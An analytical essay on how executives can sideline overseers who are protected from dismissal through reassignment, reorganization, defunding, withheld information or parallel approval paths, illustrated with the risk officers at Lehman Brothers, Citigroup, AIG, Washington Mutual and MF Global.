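# Reassignment, reorganization and defunding: how protected overseers are sidelined without being dismissed

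## What dismissal protection covers and what it leaves to management

Many organizations employ overseers, whose job is to review, approve or block the decisions of others, including executives. A bank's chief risk officer measures the bank's risks and enforces its risk limits, which cap possible losses or the size of a position. A privacy compliance officer checks what a company does with personal data. Some AI developers have staff who assess a new model for dangers before its release. Any of these overseers may have to refuse an executive's request, so some companies and laws give them dismissal protection. Under this rule, they can lose the post only for stated reasons, or only with the consent of someone other than the executives under review.

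Dismissal protection restricts management's power to fire an overseer but usually leaves its other powers alone. Executives may still reassign an overseer, moving the person to another post or taking away duties or staff while the employment continues. They may reorganize, changing which units exist and who reports to whom. They may also defund the overseer's work by cutting its money, its staff or, at an AI developer, its compute (the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, used for AI training and safety research).

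Suppose a company has a privacy reviewer whom only the board can dismiss, and she has held up a new product for two months. The chief executive leaves her contract alone but gives her a new title, senior adviser on privacy strategy. Twelve of her fourteen staff move to the product division, which now checks new products. She also loses access to the engineering files because an adviser does not need them. The product goes on sale the following week. Her salary has not changed, and nobody has broken the rule about dismissal.

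### The usual forms of protection

A cause requirement limits the reasons for which an overseer can be dismissed. A consent requirement gives the decision, or a share in it, to someone other than the executive, most often the board. A fixed term sets the date the post ends, so that the overseer does not serve from month to month at an executive's pleasure. A duty of notice obliges the organization to tell an outside body, or the public, that it has removed an overseer. Notice alone does not prevent a removal, though it makes a bad reason embarrassing, and a fixed term without a cause requirement may not prevent an early one. Rule-makers therefore tend to combine these protections. For example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international guidelines for bank supervisors, *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), pair board approval for a chief risk officer's dismissal with public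 disclosure and a discussion with the bank's supervisor.

An overseer whose livelihood depends on the executive under review has a motive to go easy, even if the executive never makes a threat.

There are also serious arguments against dismissal protection, and one recently prevailed in the US Supreme Court. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains that members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had seven-year terms and that the president could remove them only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the court struck down the cause requirement by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power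 must answer to the president, which requires that the president be able to remove them at will. On the same day, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing that institution's distinct history. The constitutional argument does not apply to companies, but the underlying concern does, because dismissal protection also makes it harder for a good executive to remove a bad overseer.

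### What else an overseer depends on

Tenure, the security of the post, is only one of the things that make an overseer independent. Another is the reporting line, meaning the person or body that the overseer answers to and that sets the overseer's pay, priorities and access. An overseer also needs staff and a budget, and needs information because nobody can object to a decision without knowing about it. The last component is a compulsory place in the approval process, so that a decision cannot go ahead until the overseer has dealt with it. The strongest form of this is blocking power, the formal power to hold up a decision until the overseer agrees. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that some banks give the chief risk officer a veto over loans but no power to approve them, because an officer who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticize it later.

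People who design oversight bodies have long treated these components as separate. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), issued by INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, sets out eight principles. The second covers security of tenure for the head of the office, the fourth covers unrestricted access to information, and the eighth covers money and staff. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether a company's compliance program is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively".

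Having one kind of protection does not imply having the others. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed the statutes of US federal agencies for seven features of independence, including removal protection, fixed terms, authority over budget requests and the power to conduct lawsuits. They found that no feature, not even removal protection, was shared by every agency called independent. They also argued that courts should not infer one feature from another. The Federal Trade Commission had once made roughly that inference when it claimed that its independent status exempted it from White House control of budget requests. In their view, an agency has only the insulation that Congress wrote into its statute. Similarly, a company's promise not to dismiss a reviewer should not be read as a promise of access to files.

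Five moves can take the other components away while the overseer keeps the job:

- A *changed reporting line* puts the overseer under a different person or body, often one lower in the hierarchy or closer to the business under review.
- A *dissolved team* is a unit that management has closed, spreading its people and tasks over other units whose managers have other goals.
- *Cut resources* leave the unit in existence with less money, staff or compute than its work needs.
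- *Withheld information* means that the overseer no longer receives the files, data or invitations to meetings that used to reveal what others were deciding, or receives them too late to act.
- A *parallel approval path* is a second way for a decision to gain approval that does not pass through the overseer, whose own blocking power may remain intact on paper.

One move can make another easier to justify. An overseer with two staff works slowly, and management can then cite the delay as a respectable reason for a parallel approval path.

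### The substitution argument

If dismissing an overseer becomes harder, an executive who wants less scrutiny will use easier measures that have a similar effect. This is the substitution argument, and some notation helps show what it does and does not imply.

Let B be what the executive gains from less scrutiny, for instance a product on sale three months earlier. Let D be the burden of dismissing the overseer, which includes severance pay, a search for a successor and awkward questions from the board. Let M be the burden of the least burdensome of the five moves. Assume for the moment that dismissal and this move reduce scrutiny equally. Without a protection rule, the executive picks the option with the smaller burden and acts if B exceeds that burden. Protection raises D by a large amount and leaves M unchanged.

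The effect of protection depends on B and on how D and M compared beforehand. If M was already below D, the executive would have chosen another move over dismissal anyway, and protection changes nothing. If D was below M and B lies between the two, protection makes dismissal no longer worthwhile, and since no other move is worthwhile either, the overseer keeps both the job and the power. The executive substitutes sidelining for dismissal only if D was below M, B exceeds M, and protection has raised D above M. On this argument, protection is still useful, but a fall in dismissals overstates the gain in oversight by an amount that depends on M.

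The argument rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that the executive wants less scrutiny. The second is that the executive controls reassignment, reorganization and funding, which is normal in a company but less so in government, where legislatures create and abolish agencies. If a board has to approve the overseer's budget and reporting line, M rises along with D. The third is that sidelining an overseer has a similar effect to dismissal. A sidelined overseer still works in the organization, remembers what happened and can talk to the board or a regulator, whereas an executive who dismisses an overseer may get to choose the next one. On the other hand, a filled post reassures outsiders in a way that a vacancy does not.

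Finally, protection from dismissal can lead an executive to sideline officials instead only if the executive respects that protection. The Congressional Research Service reports that President Trump dismissed dozens of officials covered by for-cause requirements, on the view that those requirements were unconstitutional. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) describes an effort in the same period to weaken the government's capacity. Freeman and Jacobs had earlier identified budget and personnel moves as tactics for doing so. Dismissal and weakening therefore happened together, rather than one replacing the other.

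Economists have studied a version of the argument for ordinary employees. Wasmer (2006), in *The Economics of Prozac*, modelled a firm that can end a job by paying for a layoff, by trying to prove fault before a judge, or by waiting for the worker to quit, which costs it nothing. The firm also chooses how pleasant the work is. When layoffs are expensive and business is bad, the firm gains by making the work worse until the worker leaves. Wasmer rules out a drastic wage cut because a judge would spot it too easily, so the firm applies pressure in ways that are harder to see.

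Wasmer then compared Canadian provinces with stricter and looser dismissal law, using a health survey of about 17,000 people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Moving from the least to the most protective province was associated with a rise in work stress of about 15 percent of a standard deviation, a small effect. Stress over losing the job fell, but stress from conflicting demands and from relations with colleagues and managers rose by more. Family stress showed no such link, which is some evidence that the provinces did not simply differ in how anxious people were. But the survey recorded only how workers felt, so what their managers did has to be inferred. A French poll that Wasmer cites fits the theory less well, because employees of public firms, who in France often have stronger protection, reported harassment about as often as private employees (29 and 30 percent).

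A criminal case provides better evidence of what managers did. From 2006 the heads of France Télécom, a formerly state-owned telephone company, pursued a plan to shed some 20,000 staff and move another 10,000 to new jobs, according to *Reconnaissance du harcèlement moral institutionnel* (2025), a statement by the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court. *When corporate policy warps into a criminal offence*, by the law firm Gide, explains that many of the staff were civil servants, whom the company could not make collectively redundant. Unions said that managers sidelined unwanted employees or gave them meaningless jobs to force them out, Fortune (2019) reported, and more than 30 employees ended their lives in the following years. The courts found that the company had tied managers' pay to departures and used training courses to condition middle managers to reduce headcount. The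 convictions became final in January 2025.

This is a very clear record of substitution, because the law restricted redundancies, the executives used another method instead, and courts established their purpose. But the employees were not overseers, and the executives wanted them to leave. An executive who wants less scrutiny has an easier task, because the overseer can stay as long as their objections no longer stop anything.

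### The ordinary explanation

The rival explanation is that organizations reorganize often, and overseers are affected like everyone else. BCG's *Flipping the Odds for Successful Reorganization* reported that almost 90 percent of surveyed executives at organizations with more than 1,000 employees had recently carried out a reorganization. Bain & Company's *The key to successful corporate reorganization* found that nearly half of new chief executives start one within two years. Both firms sell advice on reorganizing and have no reason to understate the demand, but public auditors also describe frequent reorganization in government. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganizations of British departments and their associated bodies in about four years. It also found that 13 of the 25 departments created since 1980 no longer existed.

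With rates like these, many overseers will by coincidence alone see their unit move or shrink shortly after an argument with an executive. Each of the five moves also has an ordinary use. A new chief executive with twenty direct subordinates will hand some of them to a deputy, possibly including the chief risk officer. A firm that has lost money cuts every department. Security staff restrict access to sensitive files to prevent leaks. Managers set up a quick route for routine decisions so that reviewers can spend their time on the dangerous ones. They may also close a central safety team because they believe reviewers catch more when they sit beside the engineers. Even a steady movement of people out of a risk department can be deliberate good practice. Some banks rotate staff between risk and business roles, which according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision can raise the standing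 of risk work.

Neither a weak official reason for a reorganization nor a poor result is a reliable sign of a hidden motive. Managers also reorganize for weak reasons, and with disappointing results, when no overseer is involved. Most of the British reorganizations that the National Audit Office examined had vague objectives, and nobody had tracked their costs and benefits, although the 51 in its survey had cost an estimated £780 million. *Reconfiguration, restructuring and firm performance*, a study of large US corporations, found that small, frequent reorganizations generally went with worse financial performance, except in fast-changing markets.

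Motives can also be mixed. An executive who has to cut a tenth of the budget may cut the risk department a little more than necessary without ever planning to weaken it. The loss of oversight is the same whatever the motive, but outsiders rarely have documents that would establish the motive, and the executive may not know it either.

### What a case can prove

Sidelining an overseer is a substitute for dismissal only if the executive chose it because dismissal was too difficult. If no rule stood in the way of dismissal and the executive still chose reassignment, something else explains the choice, perhaps the overseer's useful skills or a wish to avoid headlines. Most of the bank and AI reviewers whose loss of influence is on public record could have been dismissed without breaking any such rule, so their cases are not evidence of anyone getting around dismissal protection. The cases do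 show that an easier option than dismissal was available and how much oversight it removed. A rule against dismissal alone would have left that option open.

A case in which the overseer was protected from dismissal is more informative but still not conclusive, since the same reorganization might have happened without the protection. *Agency Design and Political Control*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that a government agency's structure almost never changes, so observing a single agency can't show what effect its structure has. Stronger evidence would come from an organization that added or removed protection while its executives stayed the same, from comparable overseers with and without protection, or from documents in which executives discuss alternatives to dismissal.

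In the absence of such evidence, five questions bring out what a particular case can support.

1. What protection existed? Without any, the case can illustrate a route but cannot test substitution.
2. Which management power did the executives use, and did they need anyone's consent to use it?
3. What decision was pending? A reorganization that arrives while the overseer is holding something up deserves more suspicion than one that arrives in a quiet year, though coincidences do happen.
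4. What reason did the executives give, and did they treat units with no oversight role in the same way?
5. What could the overseer no longer stop? The answer can be a particular trade or product release, or it can be nothing, if the overseer never had blocking power to lose.

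## Lehman Brothers, Citigroup, AIG and Washington Mutual: risk staff set aside in 2007 and 2008

The 2008 financial crisis left an unusually full record of how financial firms treat their risk staff, because a court-appointed examiner, a federal commission and committees of Congress later gathered those employees' accounts. The investment bank Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Washington Mutual failed in September 2008. The bank Citigroup and the insurer AIG survived with government money.

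None of the four reviewers described here is known to have had dismissal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did give them some cover by forbidding listed companies to dismiss, demote or harass employees for reporting suspected fraud, but a risk officer who thinks a loan is too large is usually not reporting fraud.

### Lehman Brothers: limits that executives could raise

After Lehman's bankruptcy, the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the firm had failed and whether it had grounds to sue anyone. His team interviewed more than 250 people. The risk department they examined appeared strong, with about 450 professionals by 2008, and was well regarded in the industry. Madelyn Antoncic, who had a doctorate in economics and had worked at the Federal Reserve, led it from 2004.

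Antoncic reported to the chief executive, Richard Fuld, through David Goldfarb, whose title was Head of Strategic Partnerships, Principal Investing and Risk. Principal investing means investing the firm's own money, which Lehman was about to do on a much larger scale, so Antoncic's manager had a business of his own to promote. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, his statement to a House committee, Valukas (2010) said that a proper risk function would have reported to senior management, the board and regulators rather than to a business unit. Two of the most senior posts below Antoncic were also vacant: global head of credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007, and global head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008.

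Lehman's central control was its risk appetite limit, the amount it was prepared to lose in a year from market movements, defaults and sudden events while still paying its staff adequately and giving shareholders a minimal return. Staff measured the firm's risk against the limit every day. Lehman assured the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its main regulator, that the firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances".

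Antoncic did not control that limit. According to an appendix to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the finance department calculated it with some input from her group. The Executive Committee, made up of the firm's top executives, approved it and could also approve breaches. Antoncic could grant a temporary waiver when a unit within a division exceeded its share, and when a whole division exceeded its share, its head had to agree on a response with the risk department. She had no veto over the top executives, so she had little blocking power to lose.

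Lehman's limits came under pressure from 2006, as the firm moved from arranging deals and selling them on to holding more property, loans and company stakes itself. For 2007 the executives raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) recounts that Antoncic had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion, and that the $3.3 billion limit was apparently a compromise with other senior managers. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the 2006 method would have produced one several hundred million dollars lower.

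The executives' number had some basis in staff calculations, however. Staff proposals in November 2006 had recommended $3.2 or $3.3 billion. In January 2007 a colleague prepared two more calculations at Antoncic's request, of $3.8 billion and just under $3 billion. The lower one matched the final calculation except that it subtracted a further $300 million for market conditions and the firm's own investments. Because the calculation depends so much on judgment, a chief risk officer who is overruled cannot easily show that anyone acted improperly.

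### The limit on single deals

The executives were blunter about a second limit, which capped the size of any one leveraged loan, a loan to a company that already carries heavy debt, often to pay for a buyout. The limit covered both the amount lent and the potential loss. From February 2007, the potential loss was not supposed to exceed $250 million at a 99.5 percent confidence level, meaning that Lehman's models gave only a 1-in-200 chance of losing more. The Executive Committee could make exceptions, but Lehman told outsiders that it would do so only in "rare circumstances".

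In late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing the ceiling because Lehman, which had less capital than its rivals and therefore a lower ceiling, had been missing out on large deals. Antoncic objected, partly because the terms of such loans were getting worse for lenders. Alex Kirk, who ran the business that made the loans, also wanted to keep the ceiling. Valukas found that Fuld, the firm's president Joseph Gregory and the investment banker Hugh McGee overruled them both.

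By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the loss ceiling, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it had committed roughly $10 billion more than the limit allowed. These figures may understate the excess, because Lehman counted only the part of each loan it expected to keep.

The dissenters shared an unwelcome opinion about risk, but only some of them were overseers. The executives overruled Kirk, whose own business stood to grow, as well as the risk department. In May 2007 they also replaced Michael Gelband, the head of the fixed income division, who had opposed some of the loans and whom Fuld and Gregory thought too slow to expand. The case therefore looks less like an attack on oversight itself than it would if they had overruled only the risk department.

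Rating agencies were an outside check, because they would telephone when a deal broke the single-transaction limit. When Lehman expected a call, two of its executives would phone the agencies first and reassure them. One was Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, who would soon take over Antoncic's job.

### Archstone and the October excess

In May 2007 Lehman agreed to join in buying Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, for about $22 billion. Its share included about $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that a bank buys hoping to resell it quickly. Lehman's risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input into the decision. Nobody calculated beforehand how the deal would affect the firm's overall risk, although it was obviously large enough to push Lehman over its limits.

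Two committees considered the Archstone deal repeatedly and made the head of the property business find a partner to share the cost. Lehman therefore had a working approval process for the deal, but the risk department had little part in it. This resembles a parallel approval path, except that the Executive Committee had always had the authority to approve such deals.

For almost three months, Lehman also left Archstone's bridge equity out of its daily risk figures. Risk managers explained that their models kept producing unstable results for such an unusual position. Antoncic, the chief risk officer, said she "hit the roof" when a subordinate told her of the omission. If her account is right, she had not known that her own department was leaving one of the firm's largest risks out of its main risk measure.

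The stress tests, which estimated what Lehman would lose in a disaster such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash, had a similar gap. They excluded property and private equity, which had been small when the firm designed the tests in about 2005. Without loss estimates, a reviewer can object to such investments only in general terms. When staff ran experimental tests that included these assets in 2008, one scenario showed a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity.

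Once Lehman included the Archstone stake in its figures in August 2007, senior managers could see that the firm had been over its firm-wide limit for some time. On September 7 they raised the limit to $3.5 billion, though Antoncic had questioned whether expected revenue justified an increase. In October SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent above even the new limit. According to Valukas, they asked whether the right people inside the firm knew about the excess but took no further action. Lehman ended the breaches by raising the limit again, to $4 billion.

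### Was Antoncic shut out?

Antoncic told the examiner, Valukas, that from early 2007 she believed the firm was marginalizing her and that she did not fully take part in some risk decisions, especially Archstone. She said this began after she opposed the large increase in the risk limit and the growth in leveraged loans and bridge equity. Fuld and Gregory both denied marginalizing her. In some accounts of Lehman's fall, executives sent her out of meetings when risk came up, but the examiner's evidence does not go that far.

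The history of the firm's Risk Committee partly supports her account. The top executives and the chief risk officer were supposed to meet every week to review all material risks. Antoncic said that the meetings were often cancelled and that she could not attend all of them. Members received a substantial package of documents until 2007, when, she said, Gregory cut it to a single page and made clear that the businesses would make risk decisions from then on. The page listed the firm's risks but not its risk limits, so a reader could not tell from it whether Lehman had exceeded them.

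Other witnesses gave conflicting accounts of the committee. Goldfarb remembered an active discussion without minutes, while O'Meara, describing 2008, remembered Monday meetings with formal agendas. Several members did not recall serving on the committee, or even that it existed. Valukas concluded that the full committee apparently met irregularly, if at all, after early 2007. This suggests that the chief risk officer lost her main forum because the committee fell into disuse, but it does not establish that anyone excluded her from its meetings.

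Lehman asked the heads of its businesses to review Antoncic's performance. According to her personnel file, they were satisfied until 2007, when some managers became more critical, partly because she was more averse to risk than they were. A rule restricting her dismissal would not have changed who appraised her. The criticism may have been sincere and partly fair, since a risk manager can be too cautious and several colleagues thought that O'Meara had better organizational or management skills.

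Antoncic was not entirely consistent about Lehman's risk appetite limit. In July 2007 she told SEC staff that it was a hard limit, but she later told the examiner that it was not "written in stone" and that breaches caused by rising market volatility were acceptable. Her disagreement with the executives was therefore more about how far and for what reasons Lehman could exceed the limit than about whether it ever could.

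### A new post in policy relations

In September 2007, Lehman announced that Antoncic would become global head of financial market policy relations, a newly created post, on December 1. The finance magazine CFO reported at the time that she would build relationships with government and financial officials. O'Meara would take over risk management, and Erin Callan, from the investment banking division, would replace him as finance chief.

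This reassignment removed whatever influence Antoncic still had over risk limits. The reason for it is disputed. Press reports in 2008 attributed her removal to her opposition to risky investments. Fuld told Valukas that O'Meara was the better and more practical risk manager. Antoncic suspected that executives had chosen O'Meara because his background was in accounting and he could not challenge them as she had. O'Meara had no direct experience of risk management and was not technically proficient in it. But several directors trusted him, and most employees the examiner interviewed thought he was at least qualified.

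Lehman improved the risk chief's reporting line when it replaced Antoncic with O'Meara, who was less expert. O'Meara reported directly to Fuld, as well as to the president and a co-chief administrative officer, and the SEC said that it received more information under O'Meara than under Antoncic. This is evidence against the idea that Lehman simply wanted a weaker risk department, but better communication also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a risk chief has less expertise.

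The timing did more obvious damage. Between September and December O'Meara was learning the new job while helping Callan take over his old one, which he called "wearing two hats". Paul Shotton, a senior risk manager, said that Lehman effectively had no chief risk manager in those months. The firm was also over its limit during that time, and the SEC's staff noted their concern about the coincidence.

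Nothing suggests that Lehman moved Antoncic to policy relations because it could not dismiss her. But keeping her at the firm, even in a job outside risk management, helped reassure its regulator. SEC officials told Valukas that Lehman had lost little in risk management, partly because O'Meara managed well and partly because Antoncic was still there in another capacity.

### Why the decisions gave no ground for a lawsuit

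Valukas told the House committee that Lehman had adequate procedures for measuring risk, setting limits and reporting breaches to the board, but that management chose to ignore them. The models correctly identified risks above the limits, but he said management adjusted the limits "rather than adjust business decisions". Vincent DiMassimo, who ran credit risk from June 2007, wrote in an email two weeks before the bankruptcy that risk management had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

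Yet Valukas found no colorable claim, meaning one credible enough to bring to court, against Lehman's officers or directors for these decisions. Lehman was incorporated in Delaware, where the business judgment rule protects managers who make an informed decision in good faith, even a disastrous one. To overcome that protection, a plaintiff would have had to show something like recklessness or irrationality. Lehman's officers had knowingly exceeded the limits because they expected to make a profit, and the directors told Valukas that they had agreed with the growth strategy. He concluded that the limits were tools to help the officers make decisions and did not legally restrict their authority.

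He also thought that a court would hear the risk managers' testimony with some reserve. Risk managers are by definition more cautious than the people who take risks for the firm, so the executives could have argued compellingly that objections were to be expected. That argument is sound within limits, but it also implies that the more reliably a risk officer does the job, the less any single warning counts as evidence that executives were reckless.

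By contrast, Valukas found colorable claims that Lehman had misled investors about its debts by moving up to $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of reporting periods. The law required Lehman to give investors accurate accounts but didn't require it to follow its chief risk officer's advice.

The SEC might have made Lehman keep to its risk limits. It received monthly figures on the limits and breaches, but its officials did not think it their role to second-guess business decisions as long as Lehman followed its own procedures for reporting a breach internally. Another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, criticized the Archstone deal and "major failings in the risk management process" after an examination that began in July 2008, but by then the property was already on Lehman's books.

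### Citigroup: a chief underwriter loses his staff

From early 2006, Richard Bowen was chief underwriter for the part of Citigroup's consumer lending business that bought home loans from other lenders. Underwriters check whether a borrower's income, documents and property justify a loan. Bowen supervised about 220 people. In April 2010 he testified about what followed to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the causes of the crisis.

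Bowen testified that in June 2006 he discovered that more than 60 percent of the loans in one large purchasing program were defective, because they broke Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. Citigroup was selling these loans to investors and promising that they met its standards. He reported the problem repeatedly, and in 2007 the share of defective loans rose above 80 percent. On November 3, 2007, he sent an urgent email about it to four senior figures, including the chief risk officer and Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board.

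Bowen, a chief underwriter at Citigroup, told the commission that after he began warning management, he went from supervising 220 people to supervising two. He also received a worse performance rating and a smaller bonus. He stayed at the bank until early 2009.

Citigroup's response dealt more with the loans than with the cut to Bowen's staff. Rubin testified that he or someone else had passed Bowen's email to the appropriate people, who acted on it promptly, and the bank told the commission that it had investigated his claims and changed its system of underwriting reviews. If so, Bowen's warning had some effect even though he lost his department. The staff cut may also have an innocent explanation. Mortgage lenders were shrinking and reorganizing throughout 2007 and 2008, and underwriters who left Bowen's supervision may have continued similar work under someone else, though this would explain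 a smaller department more easily than a reduction to two people.

Bowen had less power to block loans than his title implies. In the program with the 60 percent defect rate, his staff checked only a sample of loans, after Citigroup had bought them. In another program, for pools of riskier loans, underwriters reviewed loans before purchase, but Bowen testified that a more senior risk officer changed many of their rejections to approvals. Because Bowen had never had much power to stop bad loans, the main effect of losing 218 people was to take away much of Citigroup's capacity to find them through him.

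### AIG: an accountant kept away from the valuations

AIG's crisis began in a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had sold credit default swaps on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. The seller of a credit default swap agrees to compensate the buyer if a debt goes bad. As the mortgage market fell in 2007, the size of the loss AIG had to report depended on how the subsidiary valued these contracts.

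Joseph St. Denis joined the subsidiary in June 2006 as vice president for accounting policy, after working on accounting cases at the SEC. He was responsible for making sure its transactions followed accounting rules while AIG was trying to repair its controls after an earlier scandal. In a letter to the House Oversight Committee in October 2008, he wrote that he became alarmed in September 2007 when he learned that a trading partner was demanding collateral because the swaps had lost value. Joseph Cassano, the head of the subsidiary, then told St. Denis that he had deliberately kept him out of the valuation for fear that St. Denis would "pollute the process". St. Denis took this as a reference to his openness about accounting questions, including his contact with accountants at the parent company. He resigned, effective October 1, 2007.

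Cassano sidelined St. Denis only by withholding information from him. St. Denis kept his title, pay and formal duties, and Cassano did not need to reorganize anything. St. Denis described no rule that required his agreement before the subsidiary passed its figures to the parent.

The evidence for the quotation is St. Denis's own account. Cassano defended the subsidiary's conduct before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010, and the Justice Department closed its investigation of him that year without bringing charges. Later events support the concern behind the letter. In February 2008 AIG disclosed that its outside auditor had found a material weakness, a serious flaw in financial controls, in the way the company valued these swaps. AIG reported a loss of about $11.5 billion on them for 2007, many times its earlier estimates. These events do not prove that St. Denis would have produced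 a better figure in September, when market prices were hard to find.

St. Denis's resignation also shows that a sidelined overseer can be of limited use as a witness. He explained his reasons to AIG's internal auditors when he left, but the public did not learn of them until a year later, after the government had rescued the company.

### Washington Mutual: isolation, then dismissal

Ronald Cathcart became chief enterprise risk officer of Washington Mutual around the start of 2006, when the bank was expanding its riskier mortgage lending. In April 2010 he testified to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was studying the bank as an example of how high-risk lending had contributed to the crisis.

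Cathcart said management increasingly excluded him as conditions worsened in 2007 and early 2008. He lost access to the board and no longer attended senior meetings, including those where executives and financial advisers discussed how the bank should respond to the crisis. In February 2008 he approached a director and said senior management had marginalized him so much that he could no longer do his job. The chairman and chief executive, Kerry Killinger, dismissed him within weeks. Regulators closed the bank that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

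Killinger described the bank very differently to the subcommittee. He testified that he had warned of an overheated housing market from 2005, that Washington Mutual had cut back its riskier lending, and that the government's seizure of the bank was unfair. His defense does not address what happened to Cathcart, but a chief executive who believes he is already reducing risk may regard a persistent risk officer as a nuisance without wanting to put the bank in more danger.

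Cathcart could propose limits and warn about loans, but the chief executive and the board decided strategy, so he mainly lost the chance to persuade them. His is the only one of the four cases that ended in a dismissal. Management isolated him first and dismissed him after he complained, which is the reverse of the order in the substitution argument. An inability to dismiss him was therefore not the reason management isolated him.

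A rule requiring the board's consent would have applied only at that last step. It might have helped, since at least one director had just heard Cathcart's side and the board would have had to ask why the chief executive wanted to remove him. But by his own account, Cathcart had already been unable to do his job for some time.

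## MF Global: a chief risk officer's reporting line is moved

The futures broker MF Global, like Washington Mutual, isolated its chief risk officer before dismissing him. The firm went bankrupt on October 31, 2011, with a shortfall of $1.6 billion in its customers' accounts. A report by the majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2012) describes when the risk officer, Michael Roseman, objected to a growing bet and what happened to him afterwards. Roseman and his successor, Michael Stockman, also testified to Congress.

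The firm had created Roseman's post because a trader in its Memphis office lost $141 million on wheat overnight in February 2008. Two consulting firms recommended hiring a global chief risk officer, and Roseman arrived that August. According to his written testimony, *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012), he reported to the chief executive, belonged to the executive management team and gave the board regular reports. The risk framework he oversaw covered every category of risk, including liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash. He is not known to have had any protection against dismissal.

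### Profit at once, demands for cash later

Jon Corzine, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a former governor of New Jersey, became MF Global's chairman and chief executive in March 2010. The firm was losing money, and he wanted to turn it into an investment bank, so he needed earnings quickly. He got them from the bonds of troubled European governments, mainly Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which were cheap because investors feared a default. MF Global used the bonds it bought as collateral for a loan that lasted until they matured, an arrangement called a repurchase-to-maturity transaction. Accounting rules treated the deal as a sale because the lender kept the bonds until maturity, so MF Global could take them off its balance sheet and immediately book as profit the difference between the interest on the bonds and the interest on the loan. But it still bore the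 loss if a government defaulted, and the lender could demand more cash, known as margin, if the bonds fell in price or MF Global's credit weakened.

Corzine believed that a bailout fund that European governments set up in May 2010 would protect bonds that matured before the fund expired. This addressed the risk of default but did little to address the worry about margin. At first the clearing house that handled the trades required margin of as little as 3 percent, so $4 billion of bonds would have tied up $120 million. In November 2010 it required 15 percent on certain Irish bonds. At that rate, $4 billion of bonds would have tied up $600 million.

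### From the first objection to the dismissal

Roseman had power over the position while it was small. The board had delegated limits of that size to management, and he testified that he and Corzine approved them together. In the summer of 2010 they agreed on $1 billion, with no bond running longer than 12 months. By mid-September, as Roseman remembered it, the position and its limits had grown to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and Corzine wanted more. Roseman questioned whether the firm could meet the margin calls and told Corzine that the board would have to approve any further increase. This was the correct procedure, but it meant that the directors now set the limit and Roseman advised them.

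The board met in mid-September and approved $4 billion. According to the House Financial Services Committee staff, Corzine retained a search firm the same month to find a new chief risk officer. The staff took that detail from a Fortune article, but a timeline Stockman gave them supports it, putting the first approach to him on September 16.

By late October the position was close to the new limit. Roseman took his concerns to Corzine again and then to the full board, which met on November 8 to consider raising the limit to $4.75 billion. He showed the directors what would happen if bond prices fell and lenders asked for more margin, first country by country and then across all countries and lenders at once. Some directors thought the combined scenario was implausible. After a debate, the board approved the increase on the condition that it would revisit the limits in early 2011.

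Also in November, Corzine told Roseman that he would now report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer. The staff learned this from a letter that Roseman's lawyer sent three weeks after the hearing. Roseman's written statement does not mention it. In January 2011 Corzine dismissed Roseman with immediate effect. Roseman stayed until March to hand over his duties, but Stockman recalled meeting with him only once, for an hour, and recalled no discussion of specific concerns about European debt.

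### The stated reason

Corzine told another House committee that he had wanted a risk officer "more fully attuned to the broker-dealer side of our business", meaning the trading of securities, and also mentioned issues with how people worked together. Members of Congress put this to Roseman at the hearing recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012). Roseman, who had managed an options portfolio and overseen trading risk at the Bank of Montreal, flatly disagreed. Asked whether he had lost the job because of his warnings, he said he was not in a position to know but thought his views on risk had played a part.

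Corzine's explanation has some support. Stockman had spent more than a decade as a risk officer at the bank UBS, and he testified that his interviewers talked about the planned investment bank, not European bonds. Corzine was also replacing people throughout the firm. He promoted a new chief financial officer over the old one, and during his tenure the company let go 1,400 of its 3,200 workers. The change of reporting line also has an ordinary explanation. Abelow had only joined in September 2010, and a new chief operating officer needs people to manage. Stockman also reported to Abelow, so the arrangement was not just a way of punishing Roseman.

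The search for Roseman's replacement began about two months before his November presentation, so the presentation could not have provoked Corzine into starting it. But by Roseman's account, his disagreement with Corzine about liquidity became serious around the time the search began.

### What the new reporting line changed

Abelow had worked with Corzine at Goldman Sachs and had been his chief of staff in New Jersey. He was now the first to hear any warning about a trade that Corzine was running personally, though unlike the manager above Lehman's risk chief, he had no investment business of his own to promote. The House Financial Services Committee staff concluded that the new reporting line had "effectively sidelined" Roseman and left the directors without an independent view of the danger.

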